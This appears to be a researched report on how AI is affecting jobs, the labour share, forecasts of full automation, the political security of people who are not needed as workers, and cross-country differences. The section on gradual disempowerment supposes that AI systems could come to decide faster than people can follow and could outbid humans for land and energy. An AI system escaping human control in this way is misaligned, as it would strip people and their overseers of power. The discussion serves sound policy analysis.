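### Young workers in exposed occupations

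National averages can hide a problem that affects only some workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for one in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up and divided them into five groups.

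Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed groups is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms studied rose by about 6 per cent.

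The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Young workers became less likely to leave exposed jobs. Employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to do a task outright. Where people mostly use it as an aid, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. This pattern is the best reason to suspect AI, because high interest rates would not obviously produce it.

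The most serious challenge is that the market for graduates may have weakened for some reason other than AI. Among firms with records back to 2018, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The gap shrinks to 9 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for how many graduates each occupation employs, and to 8 when they also adjust for interest rates and remote work. Chance could then explain it. But AI is especially good at knowledge that people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education could also remove part of AI's real effect. The gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree.

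Two further problems make it hard to say how much of the gap AI caused. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, although their relative position was roughly back to normal by November 2022. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early warning signs and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

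In a March 2026 paper, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, TechInformed reports. They measured exposure partly by what people use Anthropic's model Claude for at work, and counted a task fully only when Claude did it without much human involvement. They used the government's monthly household survey to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 per cent whose tasks hardly appear in Claude's usage data.

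The gap in unemployment between these groups has barely changed since ChatGPT appeared. But among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting new jobs in exposed occupations was 14 per cent lower than in 2022, relative to unexposed ones, though this result is barely statistically significant.

The main weakness of their unemployment result is that it could miss the people who appear to be in trouble. A graduate who has never had a job has no previous occupation for the survey to record, and one who goes back to university does not count as unemployed. The method can detect a relative rise in unemployment of about 1 percentage point, so it could miss a smaller effect but would reveal mass layoffs. For example, if every worker in the most exposed tenth lost their job, unemployment in the most exposed quarter would rise from 3 to 43 per cent.

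The two studies are therefore compatible. Both suggest that AI has not yet put large numbers of people out of work but may be making it harder to start a career.

### The falling labour share

American businesses outside farming paid 53.0 per cent of the value of their output to workers in the third quarter of 2026. This is the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The measure covers only part of the economy, so it is not comparable with McCrory's figure of 60 cents in the dollar for national income. The Bureau also revises its figures as better data arrive. In September, *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reported an estimate of 52.8 per cent for the second quarter. The Bureau must since have revised that estimate upwards, because it now describes 53.0 per cent as the record low.

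Models of full automation predict a low labour share, but most of the fall came too early for AI to have caused it. Crosby puts the share at 63.9 per cent in early 2000. A chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that it has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. At least seven of the eleven points lost since 2000 were therefore gone long before ChatGPT was released. The causes of that earlier decline could still be lowering the share. Phillips also quotes a JPMorgan economist who finds that the return on capital has been higher since the pandemic than before it.

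AI could also lower the labour share without replacing anyone. Suppose businesses produce 100 and pay 57 of it to workers. A boom in demand for AI chips then adds 5 to output, of which 1 goes to wages and 4 to profits. Labour's share drops from 57 to about 55 per cent, although no worker has lost any money. If competitors later drove down the price of chips, labour's share would recover much of this drop, unless the chips were doing work that people used to do.

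The average worker's hourly pay has kept rising, though more slowly than productivity. In the year to the third quarter, productivity grew by 2.1 per cent and hourly pay including benefits by 1.0 per cent after inflation. Average hourly earnings, which leave out benefits and most bonuses, rose by 3.0 per cent before inflation in the year to November. Consumer prices were rising by about 3.5 per cent a year in the third quarter. If inflation stayed at that rate, an hour's basic pay bought slightly less in November than it did a year earlier.

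Productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, which is faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous twelve years but only matches the average since 1947. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, describes the recent growth as a recovery from a slump that followed the hiring surge of 2022.

### Why capability can run far ahead of the figures

Firms so far use AI for much less than it can do. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that language models could in theory speed up 94 per cent of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but people were using Claude for only 33 per cent. A model could handle repeat prescriptions, but they found no sign of anyone using Claude for this. Laws, old software and the need for someone to check the result can all delay adoption. These estimates date from early 2026 and cover one company's products, so total use is higher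 by now.

Firms also take time to reorganise. An employer that no longer needs junior analysts can stop recruiting them, as the ADP records suggest many have. If a tenth of the staff leave each year and nobody replaces them, 73 per cent will still be there after three years.

Better software alone can't do most physical work. Massenkoff and McCrory found almost no use of Claude for the tasks of cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics. Replacing these workers would take robots, which somebody has to build, install and maintain.

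Demand may also grow. If AI halved the human work needed to write a program, and cheaper software led customers to order three times as many programs, programmers would have 50 per cent more work.

Even a useful technology may leave overall growth unchanged. Dynan and colleagues cite Jones's finding that American output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years, through the arrival of both electricity and computers, perhaps because each new technology began adding to growth as the gains from an older one ran out. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. That effect would be too small to see in the quarterly figures, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics has just revised its estimate of second-quarter productivity growth by 0.7 points.

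Job and wage figures that show little disruption so far are weak evidence about the future. They would look much the same whether AI were going to have a modest effect or firms had only begun to use a technology that will eventually do most work.

### Forecasts of full automation

Forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters have different milestones in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked its panel when AI would outperform all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. These dates assume this will happen this century, so anyone who doubts that would give a later date. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before some of the year's biggest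 advances.

AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence sooner. Earlier in the year, he thought it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress could be slower in fields like management, where results are harder to check than a mathematical proof. A hospital manager, for example, may not know for years whether a reorganisation worked.

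The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a roughly 20 per cent chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. That forecast is more optimistic about the technology than the panel's answer, because it is a decade earlier even though full automation includes physical work.

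Wages could fall before or after these dates. They could fall later because widespread adoption could take years after AI became capable enough, or earlier because, in Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse before machines can do the last tasks. Dynan and colleagues consider nothing close to full automation. In their most extreme scenario, which they offer as an illustration, 6 per cent fewer people are working after 30 years.

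### Evidence that could settle the argument

Anthropic distinguishes between a temporary shock to the labour market and a lasting fall in demand for human work. Unemployment would rise in both cases, so other measures would better show which one is happening.

| What to watch | If people keep valuable work | If income separates from work |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for work that AI can't do | Keeps rising | Rises at first, then falls |
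| The gap in jobs for young workers | Closes as firms create new junior roles | Spreads to older workers |
| Average pay while labour's share falls | Still rises | Falls, even though output grows fast |
| Return on capital as firms add machines | Falls | Stays high |
| Human work needed to build machines | Remains substantial | Shrinks towards zero |

Pay for work that AI can't do, such as nursing and electrical work, is the most direct test, but a rise would prove little. People who expect the economy to adapt predict that this pay will rise as AI makes everything else cheaper, and wages in Korinek and Suh's simulations also rise before they collapse. A fall in this pay while output was growing quickly would be much stronger evidence, especially if former office workers were taking up those trades.

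The gap in jobs for young workers has hardly spread to older workers so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, among people aged 26 to 30, employment in the most exposed occupations is 5 to 7 percentage points behind the least exposed, depending on which firms they include. The lower figure could be due to chance. They find no clear gap among workers over 40.

The return on capital is already high, but market power or a temporary shortage of chips could explain that. High returns would be more informative if they lasted after firms had built far more data centres and robots.

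The last test in the table is whether capital is becoming able to reproduce itself, which Philip Trammell discusses on a podcast from the research group Forethought. If a $100,000 robot requires $60,000 of human work, counting everyone from miners to software engineers, making ten times as many robots would create many jobs. If each robot required only $600 of human work, investors could multiply their robots while hiring almost no one, and nothing would push wages up as the robots accumulated.

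American factories are not close to running without workers. Manufacturers have added 117,000 jobs since December 2025, and those that make machinery and electronic components, including chips, are still hiring. Makers of durable goods, which include machines but also cars and furniture, produced 3.8 per cent more in the third quarter than a year earlier with 1.9 per cent more hours of work, so output per hour rose by 1.9 per cent. At that rate, halving the work these factories put into each product would take about 37 years. Much faster growth in output per hour would be one of the clearest signs that capital no longer needed labour, especially if it also reached mines, power stations and the foreign factories that supply many of the parts.

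## Whether people who are not needed as workers would keep their share

A factory that runs without workers also runs through a strike. If most of the economy worked that way, every scheme for sharing its output would depend on people who had little need of those receiving the money. Pessimists think no such scheme would last. Their argument rests on these premises:

1. The people who control governments and companies share money and power with everyone else mainly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and because they fear revolt.
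2. Full automation would end the need, and automated police and armies would end most of the fear.
3. Law, habit and goodwill would not hold for long without these pressures, because governments and companies that stopped sharing would outcompete those that carried on.

If all of this is true, people who own little capital will eventually lose their share, however generous the scheme is at the start.

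### Why elites gave poor people the vote

The evidence about need and fear comes largely from nineteenth-century Europe, where elites gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites extended the vote, rather than keeping power and paying the poor to stay quiet, because nobody would have believed a promise to keep paying. Poor people can threaten a revolution only occasionally, such as during a slump, and once the danger passes the elite has no reason to continue the payments.

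Suppose a revolution would make a poor family £6 a year better off, and the most the elite can transfer is £10 a year. If the poor can revolt in only one year out of ten, they can expect transfers averaging about £1 a year, so they revolt when they get the chance. Having the vote would bring them £10 every year, which is enough to prevent a revolution. If they could revolt in nine years out of ten, transfers would average £9, and the elite could prevent a revolution without giving them the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party, built a welfare state without extending the vote.

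Earl Grey, the British prime minister, told Parliament in 1831 that he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". But historians have other explanations for such reforms, including a change in the elite's values, rivalry between its factions and pressure from the middle class. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these probably contributed. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, argue that much of Britain's elite stood to gain from a wider franchise, because it pushed politicians to provide public goods such as clean water instead of favours for a few. If they are right, democracy depends less on the threat of revolt.

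Acemoglu and Robinson's model is also less about work than its use in the AI debate suggests. In the model, poor people win the vote because they could seize the capital, and demand for their labour has no direct effect. The model also assumes that elites can never take the vote back, so it explains how people gained power better than how they might lose it.

### The intelligence curse

Trammell and Patel credit Ben Garfinkel with using this history in 2021 to argue that, if industrial work gave ordinary people power, they may lose it when machines take over the work. Industrialisation had brought workers together in cities and led many of them to learn to read, which made it easier for them to organise. In the example above, if the elite had an army of robots that never refused an order, a revolt would have no chance of succeeding and the elite would have no reason to pay anything.

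Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine also argue, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), that a government funded by taxes on AI companies gains no revenue from teaching a child to read, whereas one funded by income tax does, because the child will later earn more and pay more tax. They compare a government funded by AI companies to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

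Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects elites in such a world to have an incentive to dismantle public education and none to support a basic income, though he presents this as an unlikely extreme. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, points to a milder danger, that a government that raises most of its money from a few technology companies may start to listen mainly to them. Amodei, who runs one such company, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that democracy's implicit social contract "may stop working" if the economy no longer needs the population, and worries that this is already starting to happen.

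*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that later became part of Drago and Laine's series, claims that competition would put generous states at a disadvantage, because a state that spends less on people and more on AI can outgrow or outfight its rivals. This pressure threatens people's share of an abundant economy much more than their basic comfort. Suppose households consume 60 per cent of a country's output. If output rises tenfold, the country can maintain their old standard of living with 6 per cent of the new output, and a rival that gave its people nothing would gain little. Keeping their share at 60 per cent would leave the country much less to invest.

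### How people could lose power without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose power without anyone setting out to take it. Citizens influence the state by voting, but also because it cannot run without them. It needs their taxes, its soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and its officials and judges use their own judgement when they apply the law. If AI systems did these jobs, the state would depend on citizens much less, even if it still held elections.

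Votes might come to have less influence. Politicians might rely on AI systems to recommend which laws to pass, draft them and explain what existing law requires. Companies could spend their profits on lobbying for more automation, which would increase those profits. The owners and politicians who gained at first might eventually lose control as well, because AI systems would make decisions too quickly for any person to follow.

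In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably on dividends or a basic income but have less and less say over what the economy is for, so good living standards would not show that they had kept their power. In the extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts like this one assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. People losing their livelihoods can interrupt it. Dorrell notes that Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI in scripts after a strike of nearly five months in 2023. The following year, American dockworkers failed to get a total ban on automation but won protection against fully automated equipment. Both groups won concessions because employers still needed them, so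 they are examples of people using their leverage before they lose it.

### Why rich democracies might keep sharing

Democracy has rarely failed in rich countries. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, reports that democracies became dictatorships 69 times between 1800 and 2007. Half of these cases occurred in countries with incomes per person below $2,500 (in 1996 dollars), and none in countries above $10,000. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) also finds that high levels of development sustained democracies between 1920 and 2019, and Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, estimates an extremely low risk of breakdown in the United States.

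This record is less reassuring than it looks because every rich democracy in it needed workers, so the effect of being rich can't be separated from the effect of needing people. It may also be out of date. In 2020 the V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, stopped classing Hungary as a democracy, although the country's income was well above Boix's threshold.

Boix argues that democracy is resilient because elections correct problems before they become dangerous. Politicians who ignore millions of unemployed voters lose office to others who promise to help. But this works only if politicians answer to voters. The richest 0.01 per cent of American households gave 10 to 15 per cent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40 per cent in 2012. Voters also have to want the help. People whose jobs are at risk from automation often vote for right-wing populists instead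 of parties that promise more redistribution. *What is Work For?* (2026) suggests this is partly because they value work for more than its pay.

Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts. Governments today let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage effort and enterprise, and that encouragement would no longer matter if machines did the work. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

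Boix expects rich people to tolerate democracy more readily when they can move their assets abroad. If he is right, being able to move AI capital abroad easily would protect elections but reduce what voters could get from them.

### A fragile equilibrium

Trammell and Ho describe the common worry that a basic income would rest on a "fragile equilibrium", a situation in which nobody can gain by changing course alone but which a small shock can end. After most people's work had lost its value, the state would have to keep supporting them, and companies would have to keep obeying the state.

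They think this worry may be too fatalistic. Like Bruenig, they point out that developed countries already support many people whose work employers do not value highly. Rich taxpayers keep paying for this partly because their taxes also fund the courts and inspectors that catch any of them who cheat.

Suppose 1,000 owners each pay $20,000 a year for a basic income and $1,000 for enforcement, and anyone who cheats is sure to pay a $100,000 fine, so no owner gains by cheating alone. But if they all agreed to abolish the system, each would save $21,000 a year. Mutual enforcement therefore protects the payments from individual cheats but not from owners acting together. The recipients could stop them only if their votes still counted or they had some other power.

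Trammell and Ho recognise this weakness. By the same logic, robot owners could make one another give to charity forever, but nobody proposes relying on that, because a shock or a new bargain among the owners could end the giving. Their reply shows only that sharing could continue after people lost their economic value.

Trammell and Patel look for a source of power other than being needed for production. People may also have a say because they can do enough damage to make others listen. AI could spread this power, for example by making biological weapons easier to design. They hope society can find a way to give people enough power to demand a say but not enough to "bring the world to its knees". They compare this to going to the gym, which people have to do deliberately now that physical work no longer keeps them fit. They do not say what the political equivalent would be, though physical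 control over machines is one candidate.

History offers some support for the idea that the distribution of power depends on who can get weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of ordinary soldiers, and *The Intelligence Curse* cites research that links the spread of iron to less centralised power and lower inequality. Cheap drones might also arm large numbers of people, but weapons that depend on enormous data centres would, like bronze, be limited to a few. Surveillance could also let a government find rebels before they used any weapon.

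### What oil has done to governments

Countries that depend on oil are the closest thing to a test, because their governments can get rich without most of their citizens' work. Political scientists disagree about the results. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that relying more on oil or minerals did not make a country more authoritarian.

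Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data. They found that oil had hindered moves to democracy only since the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to collect most of the profits. If they are right, who receives the money matters a great deal. AI profits go first to private companies. That may make it harder for a government to stop depending on its citizens, but it gives the companies more power over the government.

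Whether a state was democratic before it found oil also seems to matter. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those which were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service, working courts and an active press. It found oil decades later and has shared the proceeds widely ever since. But oil provides only about 30 per cent of its government's revenue, so Norway still needs its workers and is an incomplete test of whether people who are not needed would keep their share.

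Autocracies vary much more. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 a person each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as most of the Gulf monarchies did. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account of Germany, where a lasting threat brought benefits without the vote. If AI removes the threat of revolt, rulers would lose this reason to provide welfare.

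The Gulf monarchies also complicate the idea that people are paid because rulers need their work. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work but have few political rights and little claim on the oil money. Citizens receive generous benefits even though the oil industry needs few of them as workers. They belong to the political community, and rulers want their loyalty.

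People who are not needed as workers could fare worse or better under AI than the comparison with oil suggests. Even the harshest oil state needs people to guard the palace and run the ports, whereas a fully automated state might not. Oil also runs out, which gives its owners a reason to educate people for other work. But many oil states were poor and undemocratic when the money arrived, while several of the countries building advanced AI are rich democracies. Fewer people are in a position to follow Norway's example than this suggests, since only about 13 per cent of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy, according to *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*.

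### How far pensioners are a guide

Pensioners are the best everyday example of people who keep an income after they stop working, but they have advantages that most people would lack under full automation. They paid taxes or contributions for decades and can say they earned their pensions. Many have working children who would otherwise have to support them. Younger voters also hope to reach old age, so voting to cut pensions would mean cutting their own. A person who owned thousands of robots would never expect to need a basic income, and so would not have the same personal reason to protect it.

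American benefits show how much a work record can matter. The average retired worker receives about $2,070 a month from Social Security in 2026. Supplemental Security Income, the federal programme for old and disabled people with little money, many of whom have never worked much, pays a single person at most $994 and generally excludes anyone with more than $2,000 in savings. The fact that Congress pays these people at all supports Trammell and Ho, but it pays them about half as much as retired workers, which suggests that people who had never worked could expect less generous benefits.

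People who are not needed as workers could more easily match pensioners' political strength. About three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with about half of the youngest adults. Under full automation, people living on transfers would be a large majority of voters, whereas pensioners are a minority. Their payments would therefore be much harder to cut democratically, but owners would have a stronger reason to weaken democracy because the total bill would be much larger.

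### What would have to exist first

Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the vote suggests judging any arrangement made now by how hard it is to take back. A promise to keep paying gives little protection if the people who make it can later withdraw it without consequences, so people with leverage should use it to get something harder to withdraw. Shares in people's own names meet this test better than a yearly payment that a legislature has to approve, and a constitutional right to either is safer than an ordinary law. The security of ownership still depends on the courts that enforce it.

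Elections would have to keep working when a few people had most of the money. Boix proposes limits on corporate donations, public funding that ordinary voters direct, disclosure of the ties between media and large firms, and competition policy that stops a closed elite from forming. He also wants independent bodies to supervise how states and companies use information about people. Rich countries could do all of this today, and it would be worth doing even if AI had modest effects.

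Control over force is more urgent, because whoever has it can cancel everything else. If machines replace soldiers and police officers who might refuse an illegal order, there has to be another check on such orders. A country could ban the use of automated weapons against its own citizens unless several people who answer to different institutions approve it, and could give courts the power to inspect the systems involved. Nobody has shown that such rules would hold against a determined government. They would have a better chance if they took effect while the government still needed the help of human officers to break them.

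That could leave less time than forecasts of full automation imply. The United States has about 700,000 police officers and more than 160 million workers, so a government could stop needing people to keep order long before it stopped needing them to run the economy.

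## How the transition would differ between countries

Automation will affect countries differently depending on who owns the AI and machines they use, how well their governments can collect taxes and pay people, and how their people earn a living now. Even a country with fair elections and independent courts could have little to share if foreigners owned most of its machines.

### Who owns the machines

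Suppose foreigners own half of a country's capital. If 40 per cent of income goes to capital, foreign owners receive 20 per cent of output and residents keep 80. If automation raises capital's share to 90 per cent, foreign owners receive 45 per cent and residents keep 55. Output would then have to grow by about 45 per cent for residents to keep the income they had before.

The model that Growiec and colleagues use has a term for this, ζ, which is the fraction of capital that foreigners own. Leaving aside taxes and AI software, the fraction of output that residents keep is:

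1 − ζ × capital share

After full automation, nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, so the fraction of a country's output that its residents keep is roughly the fraction of its capital that they own. Growiec and colleagues point out that foreign ownership can make a country look more equal. If a foreign company owns the robots instead of a local billionaire, incomes within the country are closer together, but the poor are no better off and the country as a whole has less.

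Taxes can recover some of the income that goes to foreigners. In the example, a 20 per cent tax on capital income would collect 9 of the 45, so residents would have 64 instead of 55, provided the investors did not leave. Residents can also own capital elsewhere, which the model leaves out. Norway's oil fund owns shares only in foreign companies, so Norwegians would benefit from automation in other countries even if foreigners owned every robot in Norway.

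### Renting AI from abroad

A country can lose income to foreigners even if they own nothing there. In *Burning the Bridge*, Levy Yeyati (2026) models firms that replace local staff with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) supplied from abroad. For example, an accounting firm might earn $100,000 from local clients and spend $40,000 of it on clerks. If it replaces the clerks with a foreign AI agent that costs $30,000, the firm gains $10,000, the clerks lose $40,000, and $30,000 leaves the country. Unless the clerks find other paid work, national income falls by $30,000, even though each remaining employee produces more.

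An exporter that does the same thing can make up the loss if lower costs win it enough new foreign customers. If it spends 30 per cent of its revenue on the agent, its sales have to rise by about 43 per cent for the country to earn as much as before.

Levy Yeyati calculates how much of AI's cost savings foreign suppliers can keep before further adoption reduces a country's value added (what its economy produces minus the inputs it buys from abroad). With Brazil's economy as the reference, the threshold is about 15 per cent for local services, however cheap the AI is to run. For firms whose products compete on world markets, it is about 66 per cent.

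These thresholds apply when wages have already fallen as low as workers will accept, so people who lose their jobs stop working instead of moving to worse-paid ones. Nobody has measured what share of the saving suppliers keep. Consumers may gain even when national income falls, because local services become cheaper. But the result gives countries that import AI a strong interest in competition between suppliers. It also gives them a reason to keep some skilled staff, because if a country's accountants forget how to do the work, a foreign supplier can charge more when the contract is renewed.

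### Why catch-up growth may end

Since about 1950, the poorest countries have tended to grow faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel explain that these countries had many workers and too little equipment, so imported machines and methods raised output a lot. This catch-up growth would slow or end under full automation, because extra workers would no longer make a machine more useful. Countries' relative incomes would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person they started with.

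Suppose a rich country has $300,000 of capital per person, a poor one has $15,000, and capital earns 10 per cent a year in both. People who live entirely on that income get $30,000 a year in the rich country and $1,500 in the poor one. If both countries reinvest half, both grow by 5 per cent a year and the rich one stays twenty times as rich. If the poor country reinvested everything while the rich one still reinvested half, it could catch up in about 64 years, but its people would have nothing to live on until then. Foreign investors could build robot factories there much sooner, but they would own the profits.

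Poor countries might even lose income they already have. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, model a country that owns no capital and exports goods made with cheap labour. Suppose the world produces 100, of which 60 goes to labour, and this country supplies a tenth of the labour and earns 6. A new technology then raises world output to 120 but cuts labour's share to 40 per cent. Labour as a whole now earns 48 and the country earns 4.8, so its income has fallen by 20 per cent even though world output has risen by 20 per cent. A government could tax the winners to compensate the losers if they all lived in the same country, but no government can do this across borders.

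Korinek and Stiglitz add that the loss may be temporary, because new capital can eventually raise wages again, unless the owners of scarce land or minerals take the gains.

Machines can also spread to countries where wages are too low to justify inventing them. Korinek and Stiglitz cite Lant Pritchett's argument that limits on immigration keep wages in rich countries high, which encourages companies there to automate. A company might develop a robot because American workers cost $25 an hour. If the robot then costs $2 an hour to run, it can also replace workers elsewhere who earn $3. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at an International Monetary Fund (IMF) workshop in December 2025 expected robots to bring factories back to rich countries and so undermine growth based on exports.

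Natural resources are an obvious alternative, since robots need metal and data centres need energy, but they account for only about 5 per cent of world income. Trammell and Patel write that even if the poorest countries owned every mine and oil well on Earth, their share of world income would probably not exceed that figure for a long time. In practice, foreigners own many of these resources, including about half of South Africa's. AI could also reduce demand for some resources by helping companies waste less, which would help the climate but badly hurt countries that rely on oil exports to pay for food.

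### How much cheap AI could help

The World Development Report 2026 is much more hopeful. According to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), AI could help poor countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. Generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income ones. It could make people substantially more productive in 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing countries and 18.7 per cent in rich ones. For every job at risk, it could therefore raise productivity in about 3.6 jobs in developing countries, compared with about 1.3 in rich ones.

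Cheap AI may be most valuable where no expert is available. If the nearest doctor is a day's journey away, a nurse who can identify a rash with a phone gives patients care they would otherwise go without. An American with the same tool may only save a short drive. The World Bank thinks countries can get such benefits by adapting small, cheap models to local needs, without building large data centres.

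The job figures cover only what generative AI can do to existing work. They exclude the effects of robots, and they do not count garment workers who would lose their jobs if an automated factory in Ohio took over their orders. Many people also can't use the tools yet. In some rich countries two in three people use AI, but in many low-income countries only about 5 per cent do, according to the United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence*. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity.

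*The Global Impact of AI* (2025), an IMF working paper, estimates that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in rich countries as in low-income ones. Better preparation would narrow the difference but probably not close it. RIETI, a Japanese research institute, has published a simulation with fast productivity growth in which output rises over ten years by 5.4 per cent in the United States, 3.0 to 3.5 per cent in emerging economies and 2.7 per cent in low-income countries.

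In this simulation, every group gains and the gap widens slowly. If Americans produced 50 times as much per person as people in a poor country, they would produce about 51 times as much ten years later. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) describes a much more serious problem, in which AI could reverse half a century of narrowing gaps. *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, suggests instead that emerging economies could use AI to catch up in the long run if they improved their skills, institutions and digital networks.

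These gains are modest and don't resemble full automation. The World Bank's case is persuasive as long as AI makes workers such as nurses and farmers more productive, but it is little help in working out what those countries would sell to the rest of the world once machines could do everything their people do.

### Selling office work abroad

Countries that sell office work to foreign companies should be among the first to see how AI affects jobs. Outsourcing firms in the Philippines, which answer calls and process paperwork for clients abroad, employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The industry was still adding jobs in November 2026, though the article identifies entry-level work as a weak spot.

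Growth in Philippine outsourcing now depends less on hiring. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reported in July that the country's revenue from service exports was rising while job growth slowed. The same month, the industry association, IBPAP, lowered its 2028 forecasts for both revenue and employment (菲律宾商报, *IBPAP經路線圖評估後下調 2028年IT-BPM行業營收及就業預測*, 2026). It now expects revenue of $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion that year (Quiambao, *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*, 2026), down from its original target of $59 billion.

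By September the Philippine IT-BPM industry expected to earn $45 billion in 2027 by using AI to raise output without adding staff, according to 菲律宾商报's *2027年行業收入將達450億美元 IT-BPM行業靠AI實現增效不增人* (2026). With 1.9 million workers, that would be about $23,700 per worker, up from $21,000 in 2025. But if the firms had to spend the extra $5 billion on foreign AI, the Philippines would gain nothing from the growth. It would be far worse off if clients such as American banks stopped paying call centres in Manila and bought AI agents directly.

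India's technology industry employed about 5.8 million people and earned about $283 billion in the year to March 2025, mostly from exports, according to its trade association Nasscom. The industry employs only around 1 per cent of India's workers, compared with about 4 per cent in the Philippines, but its employees' salaries support many builders, drivers and shopkeepers. In July 2025 its largest company, Tata Consultancy Services, announced about 12,000 job cuts, which the chief executive blamed on mismatched skills, not AI.

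Both countries also depend on money from people who work abroad. Filipinos overseas send home nearly as much each year as the outsourcing industry earns. Barhoumi and colleagues report that workshop participants expected fewer people to migrate from poor to rich countries as demand for labour fell there, which would eventually reduce these payments too.

### The United States and China

The United States is in the best position to share gains from AI, because it can tax most of the leading companies. Foreigners own nearly a fifth of American shares, so some profits will go abroad, mostly to people in other rich countries. The country's weak point is its unemployment support, which is much less generous than in most other rich countries, as 凤凰网's *美国左右两翼第一次握手，目标直指AI巨头的股权* (2026), a Chinese overview of proposals for sharing the gains, points out.

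The United States could afford to do more. American governments at all levels collect about 26 per cent of GDP in tax, while the average OECD country collects 34 per cent. Taxing at the OECD average would raise roughly $2.5 trillion more a year, enough to cover nearly four-fifths of the cost of paying every adult $1,000 a month.

China also has leading AI companies, and its government has much more direct control over the economy. In August 2025 it set a target for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027. Workers also have some protection. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised a case in which arbitrators ruled that a company could not lawfully dismiss a man just because AI had taken over his job of collecting map data. Such rulings do not help graduates whom companies never hire.

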